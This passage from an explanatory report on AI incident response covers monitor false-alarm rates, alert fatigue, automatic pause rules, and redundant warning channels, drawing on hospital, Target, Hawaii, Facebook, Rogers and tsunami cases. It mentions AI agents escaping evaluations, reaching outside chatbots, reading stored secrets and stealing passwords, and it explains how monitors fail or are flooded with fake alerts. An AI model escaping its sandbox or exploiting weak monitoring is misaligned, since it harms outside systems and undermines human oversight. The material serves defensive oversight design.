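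The result depends on the payoffs. If each message has a 10% chance of being lost, the argument breaks down at step 3 when the loss from pausing alone is less than 90% of the gain from a joint pause. A company that expects to lose only a little by pausing alone can therefore justify pausing after its first message. Changing the arrangements for communication does not always help. *Faulty Communication* found that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. Five companies that held a series of smaller meetings could therefore have the same difficulty as two that used email.

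### Good enough belief

Most replies to the paradox give up the demand for knowledge. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) replaced "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*". A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone does, and so on. When *p* is close enough to 1, people can do nearly as well as they could with common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes such weaker notions as more plausible models of what people know when strict common knowledge seems impossible.

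This helps to explain what goes wrong with the emails. In a danger, pausing is worthwhile for Larkfield if the chance *p* that Ashdown will also pause satisfies

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 2/3.

However many emails the companies exchange, each always thinks it slightly more likely that its own last message was lost than that the reply was. Common belief in the danger therefore never exceeds 9/19, or about 47%, which is well below two-thirds.

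Another arrangement allows coordination with far fewer messages and no confirmations. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate as long as messages fail rarely enough. Suppose a mediator learns of the danger and sends one message to Larkfield and one to Ashdown, each with an independent 10% chance of going missing. A company that receives its message can be 90% sure that the other has received one too. If each company pauses when it receives the message, pausing earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. With these payoffs, the arrangement works as long as fewer than a third of messages go missing.

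A conference call serves much the same purpose as a human mediator, because everyone on it hears the warning at once and can tell that the others have heard it. This makes it a better way to arrange a joint action than a long exchange of emails.

The other kind of reply concerns the players, because Rubinstein's conclusion requires each company to follow the whole chain of reasoning and to expect the other to do the same. Few people would reason back through 50 confirmations to the case in which none arrived. Suppose Larkfield thinks there is an 80% chance that Ashdown's executives will look at the long list of confirmations and pause. That is above two-thirds, so Larkfield should pause as well. A player who reasons perfectly can cooperate with one who does not, and even two perfect reasoners can cooperate if each has enough doubt that the other reasons perfectly.

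Experiments suggest that people care how news reached the other person, though they don't demand certainty. In work published in 2014, the psychologists Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker had people choose between working alone for a safe profit and trying to work with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. More people took the risk when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both than when each had learned them less publicly. This fits the idea of common belief better than Rubinstein's prediction, but participants risking small sums are only a rough guide to executives deciding whether to halt a major project.

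### When one message is enough

These limits apply to a warning only if the receiver would regret acting on it after learning that nobody else had acted. A responder who stops a dangerous run would not regret it. She needs to receive one message and have the authority to act on it, and the run still stops if her reply is lost. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face about stolen credentials, Hugging Face could likewise cancel them without waiting for OpenAI to act.

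For warnings like these, engineers have a workable substitute for certainty, which is to get the message through at least once. Course notes by the computer scientist Mike Dahlin call the generals' problem "just impossible" but give a solution to this related one, in which the sender repeats the request until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver may get the same request several times, so repeating it should do no harm. Repeating "Stop evaluation 41" is safe, but a second copy of "Switch evaluation 41 to the other setting" would undo the first.

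A joint pause by two competing companies fails the test if each would regret pausing while the other carried on. Even then, lost messages are probably the smaller part of the problem. Two chief executives talking in the same room have little doubt that each has heard the other, but each may still doubt that the other will keep the promise. More acknowledgements won't settle that, because an acknowledgement is evidence of what someone has heard, not of what they will do. The executives would need a way to check that the other company's training had stopped.

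A company can pause its own training run without an agreement if it believes the run is dangerous whatever its competitors do.

### What silence means

Suppose Larkfield's researcher has sent Marsh the same warning three times, heard nothing, and must decide what to do next. Each message and each reply has an independent 10% chance of being lost.

Assume first that Marsh is at her desk and answers every message she gets. One attempt ends in silence if the message goes missing (0.1) or if it arrives and the reply goes missing (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), which makes 0.19 in all. Three attempts end in silence with a probability of 0.19³ ≈ 0.00686. The chance that all three messages went missing is only 0.1³ = 0.001. Given the silence, the chance that Marsh received at least one of them is therefore

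1 − 0.001 / 0.00686 ≈ 0.85.

On these assumptions the researcher could be fairly confident that Marsh has the warning. But they leave out the possibility that Marsh isn't there. She may be asleep or ill, or she may have changed jobs. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this, and that an absent Marsh never answers. The probabilities of the two ways to get three silences are then

- Marsh is absent: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
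- Marsh is present: 0.95 × 0.00686 ≈ 0.0065.

The chance that she is absent is 0.05 / 0.0565, or about 88%. Absence was initially unlikely, but three failures in a row on a channel that usually works are much less likely. The chance that Marsh has the warning falls from 85% to about 10%.

| Unanswered attempts | Marsh is absent | Marsh is present and has the warning | Marsh is present but nothing has arrived |
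|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| 2 | 59% | 29% | 11% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

A second attempt is worthwhile because, after one unanswered message, there is a 41% chance that Marsh is present but has received nothing. After three unanswered messages, that chance falls to 2%, so a fourth attempt is nearly useless. If the researcher instead contacts a colleague who is also absent 5% of the time, the first message has a 0.95 × 0.9 chance, or about 86%, of reaching that colleague. The researcher should therefore contact another person rather than keep resending.

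The researcher should move on sooner if the channel is more reliable. If 1% of messages and replies go missing, a single unanswered attempt makes it about 73% likely that Marsh is absent. She must allow a reasonable time for an answer before counting an attempt as unanswered.

The calculation assumes that each message fails independently. If the company's messaging system is down, all three attempts will have failed for the same reason, and a message sent to a colleague through that system will fail too. The researcher should therefore change the channel as well as the person. She should also tell the colleague that she has already tried Marsh three times, because otherwise the colleague may suggest asking Marsh.

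## False alarms and what to do when nobody answers

Marsh may be silent because she is asleep or ill. She may also have ignored the alert because the last fifty were false. Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the danger is rare.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a monitor watches a million runs, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 95% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. The number of alerts is then

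(0.95 × 100) + (0.01 × 999,900) = 95 + 9,999 = 10,094.

Only 95 of these alerts, or about one in 106, are real. The monitor wrongly flags only a small share of the safe runs, but there are so many safe runs that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

If the million runs take a year, the staff get about 28 alerts a day and a real one roughly every four days. At half an hour each, the alerts take about 5,000 hours to check, which is full-time work for about three people. A new responder has a 39% chance that her first hundred alerts will all be false. If she dismissed every alert without reading it, she would be right more than 99% of the time.

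Catching all 100 dangerous runs would hardly help, because it would add only five real alerts. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but it usually means missing more dangerous runs, because most monitors give each run a score and raise an alert above some threshold. A higher threshold leaves out some dangerous runs along with the harmless ones. The first row below is the monitor just described, and the figures behind the other rows are also invented.

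| Monitor | Real alerts | False alerts | Dangerous runs missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Higher threshold: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 20 | 7.4% |
| First monitor, plus a second check that keeps 95% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 90 | 500 | 10 | 15% |

The last row shows the reason for checking in stages, as OpenAI does. Staged checking helps less if both stages wrongly flag the same odd but harmless behaviour.

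People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If responders behaved the same way, they would recognise about 67 real alerts from either monitor, out of 95 from the first and 80 from the one with the higher threshold. Responders using the higher-threshold monitor would catch as many dangers while reading about a tenth as many alerts. Looking at pictures is only a rough model for investigating an AI agent, and in a later experiment many of the misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Still, a developer should evaluate a monitor together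 with the people who respond to its alerts.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alerts that needed no response. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for a month. The monitors produced 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

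Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital as more than 5,000 alarms went off. About 13% of the alarms in intensive care called for any action, and 1% of those on an ordinary ward did. Nurses took longer to respond when their patients had set off more needless alarms in the previous two hours. They may have stopped believing the alarms, in which case the hospital would need better ones, or they may have been busier, and more staff would help.

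Security staff have a similar problem. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic interviewed analysts who handle security alerts for *99% False Positives* (2022). The analysts complained of huge numbers of false alarms, but most were what the researchers called benign triggers, where the software had correctly detected the behaviour it was looking for but somebody in the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. An AI developer that runs hacking tests will produce benign triggers constantly. Better detection won't remove them, because the analyst needs to know what each test permits.

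The evidence from tornado warnings is more mixed. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so forecasters have long worried that people will stop taking shelter. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that more people died in areas where more of the warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between areas, went with 12% to 29% more deaths. They also estimated that raising or lowering the threshold for issuing warnings would not save lives, because the harm from extra false alarms would roughly cancel the benefit of extra warning.

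JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which compared survey answers from more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States with local records. The actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took shelter. People did not know the rate, and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The other study counted deaths, whereas this one asked people what they did, and people may remember their own behaviour too kindly. But the survey is a good reason to doubt that false alarms always lead to indifference.

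A responder at an AI company is probably more like the nurses than the householders. Someone who hears a few tornado warnings a year can't easily work out how many are false, and sheltering in the bathroom for twenty minutes is not much trouble. A responder who gets 28 alerts a day can tell within a week how many are false.

### Alerts that Target's staff saw

The American retailer Target had working alerts and people to read them when thieves attacked it in late 2013. On 30 November the thieves installed software to move stolen card data out of the company's network. Target's FireEye detection system raised an urgent alert, then more alerts when the thieves updated their software a few days later. The data began to leave on 2 December, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report that relies largely on press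 accounts.

Target's security team in Bangalore had passed the first alert to headquarters in Minneapolis, but the company did not investigate until the Justice Department warned it about suspicious card payments on 12 December. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*, it then removed nearly all the malicious software within three days. The thieves took the details of some 40 million payment cards and 70 million other customer records. If Target had acted as quickly on 30 November as it did on 12 December, it might have stopped most of the theft.

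Target's spokeswoman said that the team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up, so the staff read the warning and misjudged it. The alert carried the generic label "malware.binary", which gave the staff little information. Alert fatigue may well have affected their judgement too, but nobody has published the figures that would show it. Two outside security experts told the newspaper that Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day, but they were guessing. The spokeswoman spoke of a "vast number of technical events" that the company logs each week, according to the Star Tribune's *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014), but most logged events are not alerts.

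The staff might have judged better if they had considered two alerts together. Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software, from a different maker, had detected malicious behaviour involving the same server. Suppose two monitors like the one in the first calculation watch the same million runs and make mistakes independently. Both will flag about 90 of the dangerous runs (0.95 × 0.95 × 100) and about 100 of the safe ones (0.01 × 0.01 × 999,900). A flag from the second monitor therefore raises the chance that a run is dangerous from less than 1% to 47%. Two security products are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real improvement would be smaller, but software that shows alerts about the same server on one screen would still be worth having.

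### Withdrawing a false alarm: Hawaii, 2018

On the morning of 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. No missile had been launched, but the state's emergency agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. The times below come from the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018), MPR News (2018) and DHS OIG's *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a review by the US homeland security department's inspector general.

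| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.05 | A supervisor starts an unannounced drill with a recording that includes both "exercise" and "this is not a drill" |
| 8.07 | An employee who says he took the drill for a real attack sends the alert |
| 8.09 | The agency tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8.10 | The state's adjutant general confirms with US Pacific Command that there is no missile |
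| 8.12 | The agency cancels the alert, so no more phones receive it |
| 8.20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook |
| 8.24 | The governor shares the correction, late because he did not know his Twitter password |
| 8.26 | The agency rings FEMA, the federal agency that runs the alert network, and nobody answers |
| 8.30 | The agency reaches FEMA, which explains how to send a correction |
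| 8.45 | The correction goes out to phones, radio and television |

Hawaii's emergency management agency knew within about three minutes that the alert was false, so nearly all of the delay in correcting it came afterwards. Cancelling the alert kept it from reaching phones that had been switched off, but did not tell people who had already read it that it was false. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her testimony for the federal communications regulator, McGinnis (2018) said that the drill checklist had no procedure for telling the public that an alert was false. Someone still had to write the correction after FEMA gave its advice. According to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the regulator concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay.

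The agency did not need to ask FEMA. Its statement that day said it had acted "after getting authorization" from FEMA, and FEMA later asked it to correct similar wording. Staff told the inspectors they had known they could act alone, but thought it wise to ask which type of message to use after such a serious mistake. This is understandable, but it was a bad time to look for advice because people across the state believed a missile was coming.

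The agency has since prepared a correction that staff can send within seconds. McGinnis recommended sending corrections over the same systems as the original alert, because someone who got the warning by phone may never see the agency's Twitter account. An AI developer should prepare in the same way. If Larkfield wrongly tells forty companies that its agent has stolen their passwords, some will shut down their systems within minutes. Larkfield needs a record of whom it warned and a retraction ready to send. Staff may also be quicker to send a warning if they know they can retract it.

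Hawaii now requires two people to approve a missile alert. This rule would have stopped the false alert, because the other staff understood that they were in a drill. Requiring a second approval makes sense when an alert can panic more than a million people, but it is a poor way to control who can stop an AI evaluation at night, when the second person may be asleep.

### Stopping when nobody answers

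Staff at the Hawaii agency said they would eventually have sent the correction even if they had not reached FEMA, but they had no set time for doing so. A default action is what happens automatically if nobody answers or decides within a set time. For example, many trains brake automatically if the driver stops pressing a pedal or answering a signal.

The usual argument for making a stop the default at an AI developer runs as follows:

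1. Silence does not show that a run is safe. If nobody answers an alert, nobody has examined the run, so the danger is as likely as it was when the alert fired.
2. Delay can be irreversible. Nobody can make an outsider forget a password that an agent has published.
3. A pause is usually cheap. Staff can often resume a training run from a saved copy or repeat an evaluation.
4. The developer should therefore stop the run unless someone shows that the flag is false.

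The first three premises are reasonable, but they don't quite support the conclusion. They would also justify stopping every run that nobody is watching, with or without an alert. As with the suspected break-in considered earlier, the answer depends on how likely the danger is and on how the two costs compare. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged run is dangerous, *H* the harm that a pause would still prevent, and *C* the cost of pausing a safe run. Pausing is worthwhile when

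*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

For the first monitor, *p* is 95/10,094, so

95*H* > 9,999*C*, which means *H* > 105*C*, approximately.

The harm must therefore be more than about 105 times the cost of a needless pause. If a needless pause costs Larkfield $20,000 in idle computers and lost time, the harm from a dangerous run must exceed about $2.1 million. An agent that breaks into other companies could easily do that much harm, but one that cheats on a test without leaving its environment probably wouldn't. Larkfield would also have to pause 9,999 safe runs a year, at a total cost of about $200 million.

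OpenAI's experience suggests that the ratio can be high. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company stopped training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which is 112 times as long as a three-hour pause. Even if a breach did no other harm, the threat of losing two weeks of training would just about justify a three-hour pause for every flag. The case would be stronger if the two-week stop affected many runs and each flag paused only one. But most dangerous runs would not end in a breach that serious, and the calculation should use the average loss across dangerous runs.

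A better monitor affects the decision to pause on every alert more than a better estimate of the harm does. With the higher threshold in the table, pausing on every alert is worthwhile if the harm is more than about 12.5 times the cost of pausing. With the second check, the figure falls to about 5.5.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August 2026. If the paged teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune describes this as a requirement to pause immediately, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording.

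Under the rule, responders need a reason to let a run continue, rather than a reason to pause it. If they can clear nine out of ten false flags in the half hour and never clear a real one, 95 dangerous runs and about 1,000 safe ones remain. Pausing all of them is worthwhile if the harm from a dangerous run is more than about 10.5 times the loss from pausing a safe one, compared with 105 times without the checks.

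Responders will sometimes dismiss a real flag as a false alarm, though. They might have done so on 27 June because they knew which evaluation the activity came from.

The rule's first well-documented trial was on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot. A person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes, so a strict reading of the rule required a pause within about 50 minutes of the event. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI found that reviewers had sometimes assumed an agent had not got out because it failed to get the information it was seeking, even though its requests had reached outside services. The company then revised its procedures for intervening. One case is limited evidence about the rule, but here the time limit did not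 make people stop the run on time.

Half an hour is also a long time for a fast agent. If the alert takes 30 minutes to arrive, which is the limit OpenAI aims for, the agent has an hour to act. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents were reading about 170 stored secrets an hour. For the gravest alerts, it would make more sense to pause the agent first and investigate afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that does this for long sessions in which a model works for a user. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm then causes little disruption as long as the user is at her desk, though she may get into the habit of clicking "continue".

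The 30-minute rule also fails if people never see the page, because it only tells them what to do when they can't decide. In August OpenAI said it was working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it had paged did not respond within "a short period of time", which it did not specify. It could use Control Room, its central system for stopping research jobs, to do this. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitor can trigger a stop through Control Room without waiting for a person.

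An automatic stop acts on weaker evidence than responders do, because nobody has removed the obvious false alarms. Responders pause only runs whose flags have survived half an hour of checking. In the example, the harm would have to be 105 times the loss from stopping, rather than 10.5 times, to justify an automatic stop. A developer can reserve automatic stops for the most reliable alerts or make them less disruptive. If the system pauses a run at 3.10 a.m. and a responder who wakes at 3.40 can restart it with a written reason, a false alarm delays the run by half an hour. Terminating the run could lose two days' work. OpenAI planned to terminate evaluations, which staff can usually repeat, but not training runs.

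### Where a default stop can go wrong

Stopping can also do damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave them unusable. A hospital that relies on a model to sort urgent messages could be worse off with no model than with one that is misbehaving slightly. In such cases *C* is far more than a few hours of computing, and carrying on may be the better choice. The developer should work this out for each kind of job in advance, because neither an automatic system nor a responder at 3 a.m. can do it. Larkfield might decide that evaluations simply stop, that an agent moving records finishes the current step and then stops, and that the hospital's model keeps answering but loses its access to other systems.

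A stop should not destroy the evidence either, because investigators need it to find out whether a flag was real. When OpenAI took its compromised server offline on 5 July, it preserved the server's storage.

A more serious worry is that frequent pauses will lead staff to weaken the system. FireEye's software could have deleted the thieves' programs at Target automatically, but the security team had switched that function off before the attack. The two experts The Philadelphia Inquirer interviewed said the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the software sometimes mistook harmless data for malicious programs and blocked email and web traffic. Target had probably disabled this default action, which might have stopped the theft, for the same reason.

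The same would happen at Larkfield if the monitor paused 27 safe runs a day. Researchers would ask for exceptions, and somebody would raise the threshold. Raising it might be the right decision, as the table shows. But staff see every needless pause and almost never see a danger the monitor missed, so they will tend to raise the threshold too far. Larkfield could have someone outside the research teams approve changes, and give that person an estimate of both kinds of error. It could estimate the misses by having people regularly examine a random sample of the runs the monitor passed.

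An attacker who learned what triggers a default stop could also use it to halt a rival's training again and again. OpenAI has accepted a version of this risk with Control Room, since an attacker who disabled it would block every request to the models it covers until staff restored the service. Stopping by default is probably the right choice for research, because the attacker gains only a delay, whereas a system that let everything run when it failed would let an attacker switch off the safeguards. For a product that customers depend on, the delay may be the harm the attacker wants.

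An attacker can also use false alarms as cover. Suppose an attacker adds 10,000 fake alerts to the 10,094 alerts Larkfield already gets in a year. The share that are real falls from 0.94% to 0.47%, and the harm needed to justify a pause doubles to about 210 times the cost of pausing. Staff who followed the rule mechanically would pause less often, which may be the attacker's aim. They should treat a sudden rise in false alarms as an incident, and find out who or what is causing it before they change the threshold.

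## Redundant channels and shared causes of failure

When Marsh does not answer, the researcher can ring a colleague or try Marsh on another channel, but only if Larkfield has arranged these alternatives in advance. Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job, so that the job fails only if every way fails. A company can build it into its warnings in three places:

- It can send the same warning over several channels, such as a page, an email and a telephone call. This guards against a lost message, but not against a recipient who is asleep.
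- It can send the warning to several recipients. This guards against one person being absent or misjudging the message, but each may leave it to the others, which might explain why alerts sent to two clinicians in Houston so often went unopened.
- It can have several independent observers watch the same run. This guards against a danger that one observer would miss, but not against a warning that gets lost afterwards.

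An organisation that uses several observers needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Suppose three monitors each catch 80% of dangerous runs, wrongly flag 1% of safe ones and make their mistakes independently.

| Rule for raising an alert | Dangerous runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 1% |
| Any of the three flags the run | 99% | 3% |
| At least two of the three flag it | 90% | 0.03% |
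| All three flag it | 51% | 0.0001% |

Engineers often choose two out of three, which beats a single monitor on both counts.

### How much a third channel adds

The usual case for redundancy relies on multiplying failure rates. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, who imagined a car with separate brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. Two circuits would both fail one time in a hundred, and three would all fail one time in a thousand. Similarly, if three channels each lose 10% of warnings and fail independently, all three will lose the same warning one time in a thousand.

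A company's communication channels rarely fail independently. Its email, chat and paging may all need the same internet connection, and if that breaks, they all stop. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define common-cause failures as events in which several things fail because of one shared cause. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of these failures, beginning with a reactor safety study published in 1975.

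The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. Let *Q* be the chance that a channel fails, and let *β* be the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all the channels. The chance that all *n* channels fail is then approximately

*βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)ⁿ.

If two channels each fail 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, that cause disables both channels 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Each channel also fails 9% of the time for separate reasons. Both channels are therefore down together about 1.8% of the time (0.01 + 0.09² ≈ 0.018).

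| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared | All fail, if half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If a tenth of failures are shared, adding channels cannot bring the chance that all of them fail below 1%. A company with three channels would gain almost nothing from a fourth, but halving the shared failures would reduce that chance from 1.1% to about 0.6%.

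Shared causes of failure matter more when the channels are reliable. If each channel fails once in a thousand uses, two independent channels would both fail once in a million. If a tenth of each channel's failures are shared with the other, both fail about once in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

The beta-factor model is crude. It covers the failure of single components and of the whole group, but no combination in between, according to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a manual for reliability software. Suppose that email and chat share a login system but the telephone doesn't. Email and chat both fail 1.8% of the time, and the telephone fails independently 10% of the time, so all three fail 0.18% of the time. The beta-factor model would give 1.1%, about six times as much, and so would greatly understate the benefit of adding the telephone.

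Channels can also affect one another without sharing a cause of failure. In *Risk Assessment*, Rausand describes dependencies in which one part's condition affects whether another works. For example, if Larkfield's email fails and everybody telephones instead, the lines may jam.

An AI developer would also have to estimate *β*. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) draws on operating experience from oil and gas installations. An AI developer is unlikely to have a comparable record of its chat and paging failures, so any figure it chose would be a guess. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that uncertainties can lead to overestimates even in the nuclear industry.

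The NRC's method for finding shared causes is easier to adopt. Its analysts group components that are alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because those are the most likely to fail together. Larkfield could list its channels and check which ones share a supplier, administrator or building.

### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about seven hours. Facebook (2021) explained the cause the next day in *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*. During routine maintenance, somebody entered a command meant to check the capacity of the network that connects the company's data centres, but it disconnected all of them. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

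The company's DNS servers, which translate web names into the numerical addresses that computers use, then made matters worse. Each was set to withdraw from the internet if it could not reach the data centres, on the assumption that its own connection was faulty. The rule is sensible when one server has a problem, because the others carry on. This time none could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew even though they were still working.

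Without the address book, many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages stopped working. Facebook's separate "out-of-band" route into its network equipment was also down, and the company did not explain why. It had to send engineers to the data centres. Getting them in and authorised took extra time because Facebook had deliberately made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to alter. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*, employees were also locked out of their offices and could not use the company's security login.

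Facebook had practised for large failures by switching off a service, a data centre or a whole region. Its staff said these drills helped them restart safely, since bringing everything back at once could have overloaded the power supply. But they had never practised losing the network that joined the regions, and the repair tools would have worked in a drill that left it running.

The company thought that tight security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a social network, but when a company's agent is loose in someone else's systems, hours spent getting past the company's own security could allow far more harm.

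### Rogers, July 2022

On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the Canadian company Rogers lost mobile, home telephone and internet services, and full service took about a day to return. The regulator commissioned an independent review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

At 4.43 a.m. Rogers's engineers removed a filter from some routers while tidying their settings. Without the filter, routing information flooded the routers at the centre of the network and crashed them within minutes. Rogers had originally rated the upgrade as high risk, but its software lowered the rating to "low" after the earlier phases went well, so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory first. NASA had been similarly reassured by the shuttle's safe landings.

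Mobile and fixed-line services both ran through those central routers, so customers who kept one as a backup for the other lost both. Customers of Fido and Chatr lost service too, because Rogers owned those brands and ran them on the same network. A backup sold under a different brand may use the same equipment as the main service, so anyone choosing one needs to find out whose equipment it runs on.

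The outage cut off Rogers's engineers as well as its customers. The network the engineers used to manage the routers ran through the routers that had crashed. Staff relied on Rogers phones and internet, and only a few had SIM cards from other companies. Rogers correctly classed the outage at its highest severity level, which required a fully staffed emergency centre, but then struggled to call the staff in. It began sending rivals' SIM cards to its remote sites nearly five hours after the outage started. Without the routers' error logs, the engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

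Rogers was also late to warn outsiders. It took nearly four hours to tell the companies that connect 9-1-1 calls, and explained that its operations centre had been cut off. Xona Partners replied that Rogers could have assigned the job in advance to somebody outside the centre. Rogers's chief technology officer had reached his counterparts at two rival companies by 6 a.m. The organisation that distributes Canada's public emergency alerts heard of the outage from the news and contacted Rogers at 9.25 a.m.

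Many Rogers customers could not call 9-1-1 even where a rival's network was working. A phone normally looks for another network when it loses its own, but Rogers's radio masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not carry the call. A channel that fails partly can therefore be worse than one that fails completely. A paging system that accepts messages but never delivers them causes a similar problem if only an error message triggers the switch to a backup. Another trigger, such as the lack of a human reply, would avoid this.

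Rogers has since added safeguards that stop routing information from flooding its central routers. In July 2024 the regulator accepted that the company had addressed the cause of the outage (CRTC, *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball*, 2024). To recover faster from other failures, Rogers built a separate management network, bought backup connections from other suppliers and gave its incident staff telephones that work on other networks. It also decided to separate its mobile and fixed-line networks. Xona Partners pointed out that this separation protects customers only if Rogers avoids making the same faulty change to both networks at once.

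### Information without a channel: the 2004 tsunami

Facebook and Rogers had channels that failed together, whereas most of the channels for warning countries around the Indian Ocean did not exist in 2004. At 00.59 UTC on 26 December that year, a huge earthquake struck off Sumatra. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii detected it and sent a bulletin 15 minutes later, but only to the Pacific countries it served, correctly telling them they were in no danger. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and India and about seven to reach Somalia. Around 230,000 people died.

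The scientists had no list of officials to call in the countries around the Indian Ocean, and most of those countries had nobody on duty to take a call. The scientists also had almost no live sea-level readings from the region, and they first put the earthquake's magnitude at 8.0, when it was about 9.1. They learned of a destructive wave two and a half hours after the earthquake, from news reports of deaths in Sri Lanka. Even with a complete telephone list, they could therefore have given only a rather weak warning at first. Such a list could have helped most in East Africa, where the waves were still hours away. Kenyan officials, who had seen the news, cleared many beaches, and one person died in Kenya. Nearly 300 people died in Somalia, although the waves there were also larger.

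Countries in the region have since built a warning system, coordinated through UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission. Australia, India and Indonesia issue warnings to the national centres, which are responsible for warning their own populations. ICG/IOTWMS, the intergovernmental group in charge, states in its report on the December 2022 test that one of the system's working groups decided in February 2011 to test the system's communications regularly.

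The 26th test, on 7 June 2023, simulated a magnitude 9.0 earthquake near the Nicobar Islands. IOTWMS had each of the three providers send messages 5, 15, 30 and 45 minutes after the start over four channels: email, text message, fax and the GTS, the network over which weather services exchange data. Each national centre logs when the messages reached it over each channel (ICG/IOTWMS, 2024). It also records whether it could open the password-protected websites with the detailed forecasts, and reports whether it would have issued a warning.

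Recording each channel separately is the most useful part of the design. If a centre recorded only that the warning had arrived, a dead fax line could go unnoticed for years because email still worked, and the centre would discover the fault only in an emergency. Separate records also help to find the cause. If only the fax is missing, the sender may have an old number, but if all four messages are missing, the centre should look for a shared cause, such as the power supply. Optus might have discovered through such a test that the government address it used had been retired.

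The tests happen about every six months, so a channel that breaks silently will stay broken for about three months on average before anybody notices. If it breaks once every five years, it is out of action for about 3 months in 60, or 5% of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to about 0.8%. Testing a channel more often can therefore reduce downtime as much as buying a more reliable one.

NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, asks recipients of a test message for the Pacific coast of North America to reply with the time of receipt, their agency's name, an email address and a telephone number. They can reply by email, fax or one of two specialised networks. The replies show which messages arrived and help keep the contact list up to date.

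The International Atomic Energy Agency runs similar exercises, called ConvEx, for the contact points that countries keep for nuclear emergencies. The simplest only test whether a contact point receives a message and answers it promptly. An AI developer could test the outside bodies it expects to warn in the same way, with a few telephone calls a year.

### Can redundancy make things worse?

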